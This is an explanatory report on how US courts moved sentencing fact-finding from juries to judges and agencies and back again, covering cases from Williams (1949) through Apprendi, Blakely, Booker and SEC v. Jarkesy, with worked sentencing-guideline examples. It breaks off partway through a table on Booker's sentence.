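# How US courts returned fact-finding to juries: sentencing guidelines, agency penalties and the results, 2000 to 2026

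## How juries, judges and agency tribunals decide facts

Two Supreme Court rulings limited what officials may decide about a defendant without a jury. The federal sentencing guidelines had been binding, and they required judges to lengthen prison terms based on facts that no jury had found. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Court held that this violated the right to a jury trial, and it made the guidelines advisory. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the US securities markets, had been trying fraud cases before its own officials and fining the people who lost. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Court held that someone facing such a fine for fraud has a right to a jury in federal court.

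Both rulings concern fact-finding, which means deciding what happened in a case rather than what the law says. This report covers who took that work from juries, who gave it back, and whether juries then did more of it. A right to a jury doesn't guarantee that juries will decide more facts, because few people may use it. Most criminal cases end in a plea bargain, in which the defendant admits guilt on negotiated terms and no jury sits. Justice Stephen Breyer, who wrote the part of Booker on the remedy, observed that even a strict jury requirement at sentencing would add jury decisions in only a minority of cases.

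### What a jury decides

In a criminal trial, the jury decides whether the person accused by the government is guilty. The Sixth Amendment to the Constitution, in force since 1791, promises the accused "a speedy and public trial, by an impartial jury". Annenberg Classroom's *Sixth Amendment*, a teaching guide, describes an impartial jury as independent people from the surrounding community who will decide on the evidence alone. Each crime has elements, the separate facts that define it. Booker's charge had three that matter here: he possessed crack cocaine, he intended to distribute it, and the amount was at least 50 grams. In his case, the Supreme Court restated the settled rules that the prosecution must prove every element and that the defendant can insist that a jury find every one.

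The judge presides, rules on the law and explains it to the jurors, who apply it to the facts as they find them. In 1794, however, Chief Justice John Jay told a jury that it had a right to judge the law as well as the facts, according to *Juries in the Federal Judicial System*, a history by the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts. By the 1890s the Supreme Court had firmly established that judges decide the law and juries decide the facts. A judge still cannot overturn a criminal jury's acquittal. Federal criminal juries normally have twelve members and must be unanimous, and since 2020 the Court has required unanimity in state criminal trials too. The right to a jury trial does not cover petty offences, those with a maximum sentence of six months or less.

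Civil juries handle disputes in which nobody faces prison. Annenberg Classroom's *Seventh Amendment* gives car accidents, broken contracts between companies and most discrimination claims as typical examples. Jurors decide whether the defendant is liable and, usually, how much the defendant owes. Federal civil juries have between six and twelve members. Judges have more control over civil juries than over criminal ones. A judge can end a civil case without a verdict if the evidence could reasonably support only one side, and can order a new trial if the verdict goes against the evidence.

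The Seventh Amendment guarantees the right to a jury in civil cases, but only in federal courts and only in "Suits at common law" worth more than twenty dollars. The original Constitution guaranteed juries for crimes but not for civil cases, and the omission nearly prevented ratification. According to the National Constitution Center, even Alexander Hamilton, who thought a civil guarantee unnecessary, admitted that this was the most successful objection to the draft. James Madison wrote the amendment amid fear of a second constitutional convention.

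The phrase "suits at common law" comes from the way England organised its courts. Courts of law sat with juries and mostly awarded money. Courts of equity sat without juries and gave other kinds of relief, such as injunctions, which order someone to do something or stop doing it. Admiralty courts, which also sat without juries, heard maritime cases. A suit "at common law" was one that belonged in a court of law. Federal courts merged the procedures for law and equity in 1938, but judges must still sort claims by the old categories to decide whether a party can demand a jury.

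The Seventh Amendment right to a jury can apply to claims that did not exist in 1791. The Constitution Annotated's *Seventh Amendment* (2022), the official commentary prepared for Congress, describes a suit for damages over racial discrimination in renting out a home. The plaintiff argued that the amendment did not apply because Congress had created the right to sue by statute. The Supreme Court disagreed because the suit sought damages of a kind that courts of law had always awarded. The same reasoning covers many government fines, since money meant to punish is legal relief, which generally calls for a jury, while money that only returns what the defendant wrongly gained is equitable relief. Under an exception for "public rights", Congress can still assign some of these cases to agencies.

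Even where the right to a jury applies, it may cover only part of a case. In *Tull v. United States*, a 1987 Clean Water Act case, the Court held that a jury must decide whether the defendant is liable but that a judge may set the amount of the penalty. Similarly, in federal criminal trials outside death-penalty cases, jurors decide guilt and a judge chooses the sentence. This division allowed a good deal of fact-finding to move from juries to judges.

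### How sure the decider must be

A criminal jury can convict only if it finds guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Most civil cases require only a preponderance of the evidence, which means that a fact is more likely true than not.

Suppose a warehouse burns down. Its owner was close to bankruptcy and had doubled the insurance a month earlier, and a neighbour saw a car of the same common make as the owner's outside that night. But nobody saw the fire start, and the wiring was old. If the insurer refuses to pay and the owner sues, the jurors may well think arson more likely than an electrical fault. That is enough for the insurer to win under the civil standard, a preponderance of the evidence. If the state then prosecutes the owner for arson on the same evidence, the jurors should acquit, because the old wiring and the common make of car leave a reasonable doubt.

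An acquittal therefore means only that the prosecution failed to meet the higher standard, so a second decision-maker using the lower one can find the same fact proved without contradicting the verdict. The Supreme Court accepted this in *United States v. Watts* (1997), where it let a judge rely at sentencing on a fact that the jury had found unproved.

At sentencing, judges find facts by a preponderance of the evidence. Giving one of those facts to a jury changes who decides it and raises the standard of proof to beyond a reasonable doubt. In civil cases, administrative tribunals and juries generally both use the preponderance standard. An investment adviser who gets a jury instead of an SEC official therefore gets a different decision-maker and fuller procedures, but the SEC's burden of proof does not change.

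### A judge with a rulebook

Federal sentencing follows a separate procedure after the verdict. A probation officer writes a report on the offence and the offender, often with information that was not available at trial. The judge holds a hearing, resolves disputed facts and applies the Sentencing Commission's guidelines, which convert those facts into a sentencing range in months. Few of the limits on trial evidence apply, and by statute the judge may consider anything about the offender's background, character and conduct.

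Booker's sentence shows how much could depend on this stage. The jury heard that he had 92.5 grams of crack in a duffel bag and convicted him. For that quantity and his criminal record, the guidelines allowed at most 21 years and 10 months. The judge then found, by a preponderance of the evidence, that he had obstructed justice and had possessed another 566 grams, about which the jury had heard no evidence. Those findings raised the minimum to 30 years, and the judge imposed that sentence.

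Like other federal trial judges, the judge in Booker held office for life under Article III of the Constitution, with a salary that nobody could cut. The complaint in that case was about the missing jury and the lower standard of proof. Agency tribunals also raise a complaint about the judge's independence from the government.

### An agency that hears its own cases

Before Jarkesy, the SEC could seek a fine for fraud either in federal court, before an Article III judge and a jury, or in-house. In an in-house case, the commissioners who head the agency approved the charges, and its Division of Enforcement prosecuted. The commissioners could hear the case themselves, but they often gave it to an administrative law judge, an official the agency employs to hear evidence, find facts and write a decision. Statutes and regulations give these judges some independence from the agency's prosecutors,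 but not life tenure.

Defendants had fewer ways to gather and challenge evidence before the SEC's in-house tribunal than in court, as Justice Neil Gorsuch explained in a separate opinion in Jarkesy. A defendant in court can normally question up to ten witnesses under oath before trial, but the SEC's rules allowed five, or seven with permission. Courts generally exclude hearsay (a report of what someone said elsewhere) and usually require witnesses to appear and face cross-examination. The in-house tribunal could accept hearsay, including sworn statements that investigators had taken without the defendant or a defence lawyer present.

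A defendant who lost could appeal to the SEC's commissioners, the body that had approved the charges. They could decline to hear the appeal or, if they took it, increase the penalty. Only then could the defendant go to an independent court, a court of appeals, where judges work from the written record and hear no witnesses. By law, the judges had to accept the SEC's findings of fact if the record contained enough evidence to support them, even if no trial court would have admitted that evidence. The record needed only "more than a mere scintilla" of evidence, in the phrase Gorsuch quoted, so judges could uphold a finding they would not have made themselves.

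The second half of the Seventh Amendment gives jury findings comparable protection by forbidding federal courts to re-examine a fact that a jury has tried, except in the ways the common law allowed. Agency findings had come to carry some of the same finality, though no jury had made them. In a de novo trial, by contrast, the court hears the case afresh and gives the agency's findings no weight. Such trials became important in June 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *FCC v. AT&T*. The Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026) interprets that decision as allowing an agency to investigate and reach a preliminary view, so long as the government must prove its case to a jury before it collects a penalty.

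### Arguments for each kind of decider

The best argument for having judges find facts under set rules is consistency. Breyer pointed out in Booker that one legal label can cover very different conduct. People can commit robbery in many ways, and the federal law against mail fraud covers a vast range of schemes. Punishing equal conduct equally requires someone to find out what each offender actually did, using the same method every time. A jury hears only one case, so it has no earlier cases to compare with, and it normally gives no reasons. An administrative law judge writes a decision that others can read and criticise. Jurors can, however, answer narrow factual questions when a court asks them. In the case that the Court decided together with Booker, the jurors answered "Yes" when asked whether the amount of cocaine was 500 grams or more.

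The usual argument for having agencies decide facts is expertise. Officials who hear securities cases all year know what a fund's accounts should look like, and critics of juries doubt that most citizens can judge such evidence reliably. The Federal Judicial Center notes that critics also say jurors act on prejudice more readily than judges do and that "runaway" juries award excessive sums. It adds that scholars still dispute the claim about prejudice.

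Agency hearings should also cost less. The Congressional Research Service's *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) says that litigating in federal court is more expensive than an in-house case, and suggests that the SEC might bring cases more selectively as a result. It is less certain that agency hearings are faster. The SEC charged George Jarkesy in 2013 and issued its final order in 2020, and he spent most of that time waiting for the commissioners to decide his appeal. One large case proves little about the average, but it shows that an in-house case can be slow.

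The first argument for juries is their independence. Jurors have no career to protect and no employer in the case. Gorsuch called administrative law judges "servants of the same master" as the prosecutors, and he cited a study in which the SEC won about 90% of its contested in-house cases against 69% in court. Those percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because the SEC chose the forum and may have kept its surest cases in-house. That could produce a gap of that size even if every administrative law judge were scrupulously fair. But the choice of forum is itself a fair ground for complaint. British officials in colonial America had a similar choice and steered cases into admiralty courts without juries, where they expected to win more often. The Declaration of Independence lists the denial of jury trial among its grievances.

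Life tenure answers part of this worry, but the founders' generation did not think it was enough. William Blackstone, the English jurist they read most, warned that judges drawn from a select class would unintentionally favor people of their own rank. A jury adds the judgment of people who hold no office. It can also refuse to convict, which makes it a check on the state as well as a finder of facts. Rose (2026), writing in the *Syracuse Law Review*, counts jury trial among the country's greatest contributions to human rights, on the founders' theory that it protects every other right from the government.

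Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in Jarkesy, listed benefits of agency hearings, including efficiency, expertise, uniformity and political accountability. She acknowledged that others might think a jury the better check on government, but concluded that the choice belonged to Congress. The Supreme Court's majority replied that efficiency alone cannot justify denying someone a jury, since the government could nearly always point to some slight public advantage in doing without one.

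## How sentencing moved to judge-found facts under commission rules, 1949 to 1999

For most of the twentieth century, US legislatures set wide limits for each crime and let judges choose the sentence. A judge could consider almost anything and rarely had to explain the choice. The Supreme Court approved this practice in *Williams v. New York* (1949). A jury had convicted Williams of a murder committed during a burglary and unanimously recommended life in prison. Five weeks later, the trial judge sentenced him to death. The judge cited thirty other burglaries, none of which had led to a conviction, and a probation report that described him as a "menace to society".

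Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that trial rules keep out evidence of a defendant's other misdeeds so that jurors don't convict him for those instead. But a judge choosing a sentence needs that information, he reasoned, because punishment should fit the offender as well as the crime. Black thought the main aim of sentencing was now to reform offenders, which required reports on their families, schooling, health and work. He argued that cross-examining every source would take far too long. He added that the Constitution would have allowed the judge to impose death without giving a reason.

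Black believed that careful study of offenders had mostly led to milder punishment, though Williams's case was a poor example. Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting, wrote that the jury speaks for the community and that a judge should hesitate to impose a harsher sentence than the jury recommends. Lawyers still argue about the case. *Making the Right Call for Confrontation at Felony Sentencing*, a law journal article, cautions courts against continuing to follow it because it lets them lengthen sentences using statements the defendant never had a chance to test.

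### The complaint about disparity

In the federal system, Congress set the maximum sentence, the judge picked a term below it, and a parole board later decided when to release the prisoner. By the 1970s many people had stopped believing that prisons reformed anyone, which made so much discretion hard to defend. Marvin Frankel, a federal trial judge in New York, made the best-known attack on it in *Criminal Sentences* (1973). He called judges' sentencing powers "terrifying and intolerable" in a society devoted to the rule of law, and proposed a commission to write sentencing rules.

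In *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (1974), Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge sent identical case files to federal trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont and asked what sentence each would impose. For one extortion case, the answers ranged from three years in prison to twenty years and a $65,000 fine. Because every judge read the same file, differences between offenders could not explain the gap.

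Some states acted before Congress did. Minnesota's commission had guidelines in force by 1980, and Pennsylvania and Washington followed within a few years. Congress then passed the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which the Supreme Court described in *Mistretta v. United States* (1989). The Act abolished parole for future offenders, so that prisoners would serve the term the judge announced, less a reduction for good behaviour. It also created the US Sentencing Commission, with seven voting members, at least three of them federal judges, to write guidelines that would bind the courts. The Senate Judiciary Committee had considered and rejected making the guidelines advisory.

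Congress also required narrow ranges, in which the top could ordinarily exceed the bottom by no more than 25% or six months, whichever was greater. The commission therefore needed many ranges to cover everything from probation to life imprisonment, and it needed facts to determine which range applied to an offender.

### How the guidelines worked

The guidelines took effect in November 1987. A judge began with the base offence level, a number for the seriousness of the crime. For drug crimes, a table set this level by the quantity of drugs. The judge then added levels for enhancements, such as two for a gun kept with the drugs, and for conduct that could occur in any type of crime, such as leading a group or obstructing justice. An offender who admitted responsibility usually got two or three levels off.

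The rule on "relevant conduct" determined which acts went into this sum. For drug dealing, fraud and other crimes measured by amount, the judge had to count everything in the same course of conduct or common plan as the crime of conviction, whether or not the prosecutor had charged it. The judge could also hold an offender responsible for what accomplices foreseeably did as part of a joint scheme. The Commission had a reasonable concern that if only charged crimes counted, prosecutors could set the sentence by choosing what to charge, and two people who had done the same thing could receive very different sentences. But the rule also let prosecutors charge the sale that was easiest to prove and bring in the rest at sentencing.

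The judge separately scored the offender's record, assigning points for earlier sentences according to their length. The total determined which of six criminal history categories the offender fell into. The sentencing table had 43 rows for the offence levels and six columns for the categories, and each cell gave a range in months. Level 43 meant life imprisonment in every column.

A judge could depart from the range only after finding an aggravating or mitigating circumstance that the Commission had not adequately considered, and had to give a specific reason. Prosecutors could appeal a sentence below the range, and defendants could appeal one above it. Prosecutors could also ask for a lower sentence for a defendant who helped them catch others.

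Suppose that in 1995 a jury convicts a woman with no criminal record of selling 600 grams of powder cocaine, and nobody disputes the weight. By statute, she faces between five and forty years. A probation officer then reports that an informant bought another three kilograms from her over the previous year. The judge thinks the informant is probably telling the truth, that a pistol in her flat was probably there to guard the drugs, and that she lied on the witness stand. The tables of the period give these results, with each finding added to those above it:

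| Finding | Offence level | Range in months |
|---|---|---|
| Jury: she sold 600 grams | 26 | 63–78 |
| Judge: she sold three more kilograms | 30 | 97–121 |
| Judge: she kept a gun with the drugs | 32 | 121–151 |
| Judge: she lied at trial | 34 | 151–188 |

For the undisputed sale alone, the judge could ordinarily have sentenced her to no more than six and a half years. After the three findings, the judge ordinarily had to sentence her to at least twelve years and seven months. The informant's word accounts for almost three years of that increase. If the prosecutor had charged her with selling the three kilograms, jurors might well have acquitted her, since the only witness would have been an informant with his own reasons to please the government.

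### Why binding rules changed the stakes

Judges had always relied on facts that no jury had found. Before the guidelines took effect in 1987, a judge could have believed an informant, added ten years to a defendant's sentence as a result and never mentioned the informant. In some ways the guidelines helped defendants, who could now see which facts would lengthen their sentences, contest those facts at a hearing and appeal if the judge misapplied the rules.

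But under the old system, a guilty verdict alone exposed her to the full statutory maximum. Under the guidelines, the verdict and her clean record would normally have limited her sentence to 78 months, and the judge's finding on a disputed fact removed that limit. The judge also could no longer choose what to do about the fact. A judge who believed the informant but thought six years was enough still had to move to the higher range, unless there was a ground for departure.

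The guidelines also weakened the case for informal fact-finding. Black had defended it in Williams because judges needed to understand the whole person to reform him. In the 1984 Act, Congress rejected rehabilitation as a reason for imprisonment. It listed eleven offender characteristics for the Commission to consider, including age, education and family ties. The Commission made only three of them a required part of the calculation, as Justice Antonin Scalia pointed out in Mistretta, and declared the others not ordinarily relevant. Judges were now mostly deciding what had happened in a crime, which is usually a jury's job, but they were using procedures designed for studying a person's character.

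### How the Supreme Court allowed it

The Court had held in *In re Winship* (1970) that prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt every fact necessary to constitute the crime charged. But legislators could avoid that rule if they were free to take a fact out of the definition of a crime and call it a sentencing factor. Priester (1998), in *Law and Contemporary Problems*, imagined a state that replaced all its violent crimes with a single offence of knowingly causing injury, punishable by thirty days in jail. Everything else, including the offender's intent and whether the victim died, would become an enhancement that could raise the sentence as far as life imprisonment or death.

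In 1982, Pennsylvania passed a law requiring at least five years in prison for certain violent crimes if the judge found, by a preponderance of the evidence, that the offender had "visibly possessed a firearm". The law stated that visible possession was not an element of the crime. The Supreme Court upheld the law five to four in *McMillan v. Pennsylvania* (1986). Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the legislature had fixed the weight of a factor judges had always considered, without raising any maximum sentence or redefining any crime. He added that the case might be different if the finding were "a tail which wags the dog of the substantive offense".

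The defendants accepted that a judge with discretion could take the gun into account, but argued that a binding rule was different. Rehnquist had "some difficulty fathoming" why extra guidance from the legislature should matter. The case of Dennison, one of the four defendants, shows why it could. At 73, he had shot and seriously wounded a local youth he suspected of stealing from him. His judge knew about the gun and still thought 11½ to 23 months was the right sentence, but the 1982 law would have required at least five years. Nobody could seriously doubt that Dennison had a gun, so a jury would probably not have helped him. His case is better evidence that a binding rule takes away a judge's discretion than that a judge might get the facts wrong.

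Three years later, the Court upheld the federal guidelines in Mistretta. John Mistretta had received 18 months for a cocaine conspiracy. He argued that Congress had handed too much of its lawmaking power to the Commission and, as the Federal Judicial Center recounts, that the President's power to appoint and remove commissioners threatened the independence of the judges who served on it. Eight justices rejected both arguments. They reasoned that setting penalties for hundreds of crimes was intricate work and that Congress had given the Commission detailed instructions. Mistretta had not raised the right to a jury, so the decision did not settle whether the guidelines violated it.

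Scalia dissented alone. He wrote that the guidelines had "the force and effect of laws", since an appeals court would reverse a judge who ignored them, and he called the Commission "a sort of junior-varsity Congress". He gave antitrust crimes as an example of how much policy it was making. Before the guidelines, only 39% of antitrust offenders went to prison, for 45 days on average. The lowest new range for a first offender was two to eight months. His objection concerned who may make law, but it also bears on juries. If the guidelines were laws, the top of a range was a legal limit on the sentence, and a fact that raised the limit worked much like an element of a more serious crime.

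The relevant-conduct rule had its hardest test in *United States v. Watts* (1997), which involved two defendants whose sentencing judges had counted conduct of which juries had acquitted them. Police had found crack cocaine in Vernon Watts's kitchen and two loaded guns in his bedroom closet. A jury convicted him of the drug offence but acquitted him of using a gun in connection with it. The judge found that he had probably possessed the guns in connection with the offence and raised his offence level by two. The other defendant, Putra, was charged over the sale of one ounce of cocaine on one day and five ounces the next. The jury convicted her only of the one-ounce sale, but the judge counted both amounts. For a first offender, that would have raised the sentencing range from 15–21 months to 27–33 months.

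The Supreme Court approved both calculations because an acquittal shows only a reasonable doubt. It added that counting the conduct did not punish the defendant for the acquitted crime, because the sentence was still for the crime of conviction. All but one of the federal appeals courts that had considered the question already took this view. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, and *The Virginian-Pilot* reported that he found it "repugnant" that a charge the prosecution could not prove might bring "the same punishment as if it had been so proved". Justice Anthony Kennedy also dissented, because the Court had decided the matter without full briefing or oral argument. The majority's reasoning about standards of proof is sound, but it does not answer Stevens's objection. Under this rule, a jury's decision to acquit on the larger of two charges may make no difference to the sentence.

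In *Almendarez-Torres v. United States* (1998), the Court went beyond *McMillan* and let a judge's finding raise the maximum sentence. Hugo Almendarez-Torres pleaded guilty to returning to the United States after deportation. The maximum sentence for that crime was two years, or twenty for someone deported after a conviction for an aggravated felony. His indictment mentioned no such conviction, but he admitted to three. The guidelines range was 77 to 96 months, and the judge imposed 85. The Court upheld the sentence by five votes to four.

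Justice Stephen Breyer, who had served on the first Sentencing Commission, wrote the opinion. He argued that a criminal record was perhaps the most traditional reason for a longer sentence, and that defendants almost never disputed it. Requiring prosecutors to prove it at trial could hurt defendants by telling jurors about their earlier crimes. These are good reasons for treating criminal records as a special case, but Breyer also made a broader argument. He said the mandatory minimum in McMillan could be harsher on a defendant than a higher maximum, because a judge must impose at least the minimum but need not impose the maximum. He concluded that judges could find the facts that triggered either one, although the same comparison might equally support leaving both to the jury.

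### The warning in Jones

The majority changed a year later, in *Jones v. United States* (1999). Nathaniel Jones and two other men had held up two people, and Jones had driven off in one victim's car. One of his accomplices had pushed a gun into that victim's ear, perforating his eardrum and causing some permanent hearing loss. The federal carjacking statute set a maximum of 15 years, rising to 25 if serious injury resulted and to life if someone died. The indictment did not mention injury, and the trial court told Jones he faced at most 15 years for the carjacking and did not ask the jury to decide whether the victim was seriously injured. The judge then found serious injury by a preponderance of the evidence and sentenced Jones to 25 years.

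The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Justice Clarence Thomas, who had been in the majority in Almendarez-Torres, joined the four justices who had dissented there. Justice David Souter wrote that if injury was only a sentencing factor, then death presumably was too. Jurors could then convict someone of a crime that carried 15 years and a judge could turn it into one that carried life, which would reduce the jury's role to "low-level gatekeeping".

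Souter conceded that historians had found no early case that settled the question. Under eighteenth-century English law, however, most felonies carried fixed sentences, so jurors could control the punishment through their verdict. They sometimes convicted a defendant of a lesser crime to spare him a harsher penalty, which Blackstone called "pious perjury". In a footnote, Souter stated the principle that any fact that raises the maximum penalty for a crime, other than an earlier conviction, must appear in the indictment, and prosecutors must prove it to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt.

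Souter did not make this a binding rule, because earlier cases had only suggested it. The majority avoided the constitutional question by interpreting the carjacking statute as creating three separate crimes. Kennedy, dissenting, warned of disruption in the states that had tried to make their sentences more consistent. Souter replied that legislators could still decide which facts mattered and how much, and that the principle concerned only how courts found those facts. He did not say whether the top of a guidelines range counted as a maximum penalty.

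## Apprendi, Blakely and Booker, 2000 to 2005

The principle in Souter's footnote became binding law a year later, in *Apprendi v. New Jersey*. Charles Apprendi fired several bullets into the home of the first black family to move into a neighbourhood in Vineland, New Jersey, according to Gillman, Graber and Whittington's casebook *American Constitutionalism*. He said he did not want them there because of their race, but later retracted the statement. In a plea bargain, he admitted possessing a firearm for an unlawful purpose, which carried five to ten years in prison. The charge did not mention race.

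Under the plea agreement, the prosecutor could still ask for a longer sentence under New Jersey's hate-crime law. That law raised the maximum to twenty years if the judge found, by a preponderance of the evidence, that the offender had meant to intimidate someone because of race or another listed trait. The judge found that Apprendi had that intent and sentenced him to twelve years, two more than the maximum for the crime he had admitted.

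### A ceiling that only a jury can raise

In *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000), the Supreme Court set the sentence aside by five votes to four, with Justice John Paul Stevens writing for the same majority as in *Jones*. The Court held that a jury must find, beyond a reasonable doubt, any fact that "increases the penalty for a crime beyond the prescribed statutory maximum". The only exception is "the fact of a prior conviction", which preserved the holding of *Almendarez-Torres*. A defendant can also give up this protection by admitting the fact.

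New Jersey had argued that racial purpose was a sentencing factor, not an element of a crime. Stevens thought the label irrelevant. He reasoned that the state was punishing Apprendi both for the gun and for his racial motive, so the same safeguards had to apply to both accusations.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote the main dissent. She preferred to judge each sentencing law on several factors, as the Court had done in McMillan, and she pointed out that legislators could evade the new rule by redrafting. New Jersey could make twenty years the maximum for every unlawful possession of a gun, then cap the sentence at ten if the judge found no racial purpose. The judge would then decide the same question as before, by the same low standard, without a jury. Justice Stephen Breyer, who also dissented, later conceded that politics would make such rewriting difficult, because legislators would have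 to vote for very long maximum sentences for ordinary crimes and trust judges to reduce them. Still, the weakness O'Connor found was real, because the rule protects a defendant only if the law sets a maximum below the sentence the judge wants to impose.

In 2002, the Court extended the *Apprendi* rule to the death penalty but not to mandatory minimums. Arizona allowed a death sentence only if the judge, sitting alone, found at least one of ten aggravating factors. The Court had approved that system in 1990, but in *Ring v. Arizona* it held that a jury must find the factor. In *Harris v. United States*, a judge had found that Harris brandished a gun during a drug crime, which raised his minimum sentence from five years to seven without changing the maximum. The Court held that a jury did not have to make that finding. Breyer cast the deciding vote because he did not accept *Apprendi*, although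 he could not easily distinguish the two cases logically.

The larger uncertainty was whether Apprendi applied to sentencing guidelines. The majority had expressly declined to say whether its rule covered the federal guidelines. Most courts concluded that the rule did not apply, because an enhancement usually left the sentence well below the statutory maximum. By O'Connor's count, only the Kansas Supreme Court had used Apprendi against a guidelines system before June 2004.

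### Fifty-three months or ten years

Ralph Blakely kidnapped his estranged wife, Yolanda, from their orchard home in Washington State in 1998. He bound her with duct tape, forced her at knifepoint into a wooden box in his pickup truck and begged her to drop their divorce case. He ordered their 13-year-old son to follow in another car and threatened to harm Yolanda with a shotgun if the boy refused. The boy escaped at a petrol station and got help, but Blakely drove on to Montana, where police arrested him at a friend's house.

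Prosecutors charged Blakely with first-degree kidnapping, then let him plead guilty to second-degree kidnapping involving domestic violence and use of a firearm. Washington's criminal code set a ten-year maximum for that class of crime. But the state's binding sentencing guidelines set a standard range of 49 to 53 months for Blakely. A judge could exceed that range only for "substantial and compelling reasons", and had to rely on facts not already used to calculate it.

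As agreed, the prosecutor recommended a sentence within the range. After hearing Yolanda describe the kidnapping, the judge imposed 90 months instead, because Blakely had acted with "deliberate cruelty", one of the grounds the law listed for a longer sentence. Blakely objected. The judge then held a three-day hearing without a jury, took evidence from the family, a police officer and medical experts, wrote 32 findings of fact, and kept the sentence at 90 months.

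This process was far more careful than the one behind Williams's death sentence, and few readers of the facts will doubt that Blakely was cruel. The Supreme Court still invalidated his sentence in *Blakely v. Washington* (2004), with the same five justices in the majority as in *Apprendi*. Washington's lawyers argued that the statutory maximum was ten years, well above the 90 months Blakely received. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion instead defined the statutory maximum as the longest sentence a judge can impose based only on the jury's verdict and the defendant's own admissions. For Blakely, that was 53 months. An appeals court would have reversed a 90-month sentence based only on the facts in his guilty plea.

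The definition made Apprendi a much broader rule. Courts had previously looked for the maximum sentence in the statute that defined the crime. Now they also had to check whether a binding sentencing rule set a lower maximum, and states and the federal government had spent twenty years writing such rules.

### Scalia's argument

Scalia argued that jury trial gives the people control over the courts, as voting gives them control over legislators. They have little control if a conviction on a small charge lets the judge punish a large one. If legislators could label any fact a sentencing factor, a judge might sentence someone for murder after a jury had convicted him only of making an illegal lane change as he fled the scene.

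The dissenters agreed that this would go too far, but they wanted courts to stop such abuses case by case. Scalia replied that nobody could say how far was too far. Blakely's sentence was almost 70% above the top of his range, and Washington's courts had upheld a 15-year sentence where the standard maximum was one year, and a four-year sentence where it was three months. Judges could disagree about whether any of these was excessive, and nobody could prove either side wrong. Scalia thought it implausible that the framers, who put juries into the Constitution because they distrusted government, would have let judges decide by intuition how large the jury's role should be.

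He also had to explain why a judge with complete discretion was acceptable when a judge with limited discretion was not. He compared two imaginary burglary laws. Under the first, burglary carries 10 to 40 years, and every burglar knows he is risking 40. Under the second, it carries 10 years, with another 30 for using a gun. The second law gives a burglar who didn't use a gun a legal right to the shorter sentence, so a jury must decide whether he used one. Under the first law, the judge may consider the gun, but the burglar has no right to a lower sentence if he didn't use one.

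The distinction is coherent and explains why Williams survived. But it also means that a state that wants judges to keep deciding about guns can repeal the second law and pass the first. Burglars would then lose their ten-year maximum without gaining the right to have a jury decide about guns.

### The warnings about guidelines and prosecutors

O'Connor thought many states would do roughly that. Before Washington's reform of 1981, a man convicted of second-degree kidnapping could receive anything from probation to ten years, and much depended on the judge. The reform kept the ten-year maximum, but defendants could now learn what sentence to expect and which facts might change it, and they had a proper appeal. She cited research finding that racial disparity in the state's sentencing had fallen substantially, and that the remaining disparity was concentrated where judges still had unreviewed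 discretion. She wrote that the majority had imposed a "constitutional tax" on such reforms, and that legislators who found it too burdensome would give the discretion back to judges.

Some of the problems she listed are hard to dismiss. A prosecutor cannot allege in an indictment that the defendant will lie at trial. If a trial revealed for the first time that a drug dealer sold mainly to children, it would be too late to charge it, and the rule against trying someone twice for the same offence might prevent a second prosecution. And if an enhancement depended on past misconduct, the state would have to pay for a separate hearing to keep evidence of that misconduct from prejudicing the jurors.

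Scalia answered that guidelines could continue if juries decided the disputed facts. After the Kansas ruling, that state's legislators had kept their guidelines and given the aggravating facts to juries. O'Connor replied that one state was little evidence. She was right that Kansas was only one state, but she had no example of a state that had responded by abandoning its guidelines. Justice Anthony Kennedy added in his dissent that legislators and judges had developed sentencing reform together over two decades, and that the majority was ending that collaboration.

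Breyer's dissent went further into how trials and plea bargains work. He agreed that the difference between a sentencing factor and an element of a more serious crime was often just a label. A law that gives ten years for bank robbery and fifteen if the robber has a gun works the same way whichever term legislators use for the gun. But he thought every way of complying with the majority's rule was worse than the problem. Fixed sentences for each crime would punish very different conduct identically. Full discretion for judges would bring back the disparities of the 1970s. Writing every aggravating fact into the definition of the crime would produce what he called a "17-element robbery crime". A man who claims he sold no drugs would then have to tell the same jury that, if he did sell them, he sold less than 500 grams. A second jury for sentencing would avoid this, but would take a great deal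 of time and money.

Breyer expected legislators to look for savings and prosecutors to gain power. If a judge may base a sentence only on facts the prosecutor charges and proves, the prosecutor decides which facts affect it. Over 90% of defendants plead guilty, and for them the sentencing hearing had been the only time a judge independently examined the evidence. Breyer drew on Stephanos Bibas, a law professor and former prosecutor, who argued that Apprendi would make defendants bargain away issues such as drug quantity that they could previously have contested before a judge.

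Scalia answered that an extra element also gives the defendant bargaining power, because he can threaten to make the prosecutor prove it beyond a reasonable doubt. He added that defendants who preferred a judge could waive the jury, and that the main association of criminal defence lawyers had filed a brief supporting Blakely. Breyer replied that a state could refuse selective waivers and make a defendant either admit all 17 elements or contest all 17 at trial.

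Both descriptions of bargaining can be true for different defendants. The higher standard of proof helps someone like the cocaine seller in the earlier example a lot, because his extra three kilograms depended on one informant's word, but it barely helps someone like Dennison, whose gun nobody could seriously have doubted. Scalia answered the complaint that few people would ever see a jury by saying that the Sixth Amendment guarantees the right to a jury trial, not a particular number of trials.

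The majority said the federal guidelines were not before it. O'Connor did not think that would protect them from the ruling. Washington State judges had kept some choice about when to exceed the range, while the federal guidelines required a higher range as soon as the judge found certain facts. Courts had sentenced 272,191 federal defendants since Apprendi, nearly all under the guidelines, and 8,320 appeals involving a sentence were pending. The New York Times noted that Breyer had helped write the federal system as a Senate lawyer in the 1970s. Within days of Blakely, trial judges had to decide whether the federal guidelines were still lawful.

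### Booker and Fanfan

One of those judges was about to sentence a man named Fanfan for a cocaine conspiracy. The jury had found that the conspiracy involved at least 500 grams, for which the guidelines allowed at most 78 months. The judge found that Fanfan was responsible for 2.5 kilograms of powder and 261.6 grams of crack, and that he had been an organiser or leader. Those findings raised the guideline range to 188 to 235 months. The judge had just read Blakely and decided he could not use them, so he sentenced Fanfan on the verdict alone.

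The Supreme Court heard the government's appeal in that case together with Booker's in October 2004, and decided both on 12 January 2005. Booker's judge had applied the guidelines in the ordinary way. Given his criminal record, which was long, each finding moved him as follows:

| Finding | Offence level | Range in months |
|---|---|---|
| Jury: at least 50 grams of crack, on evidence of 92.5 | 32 | 210–262 |
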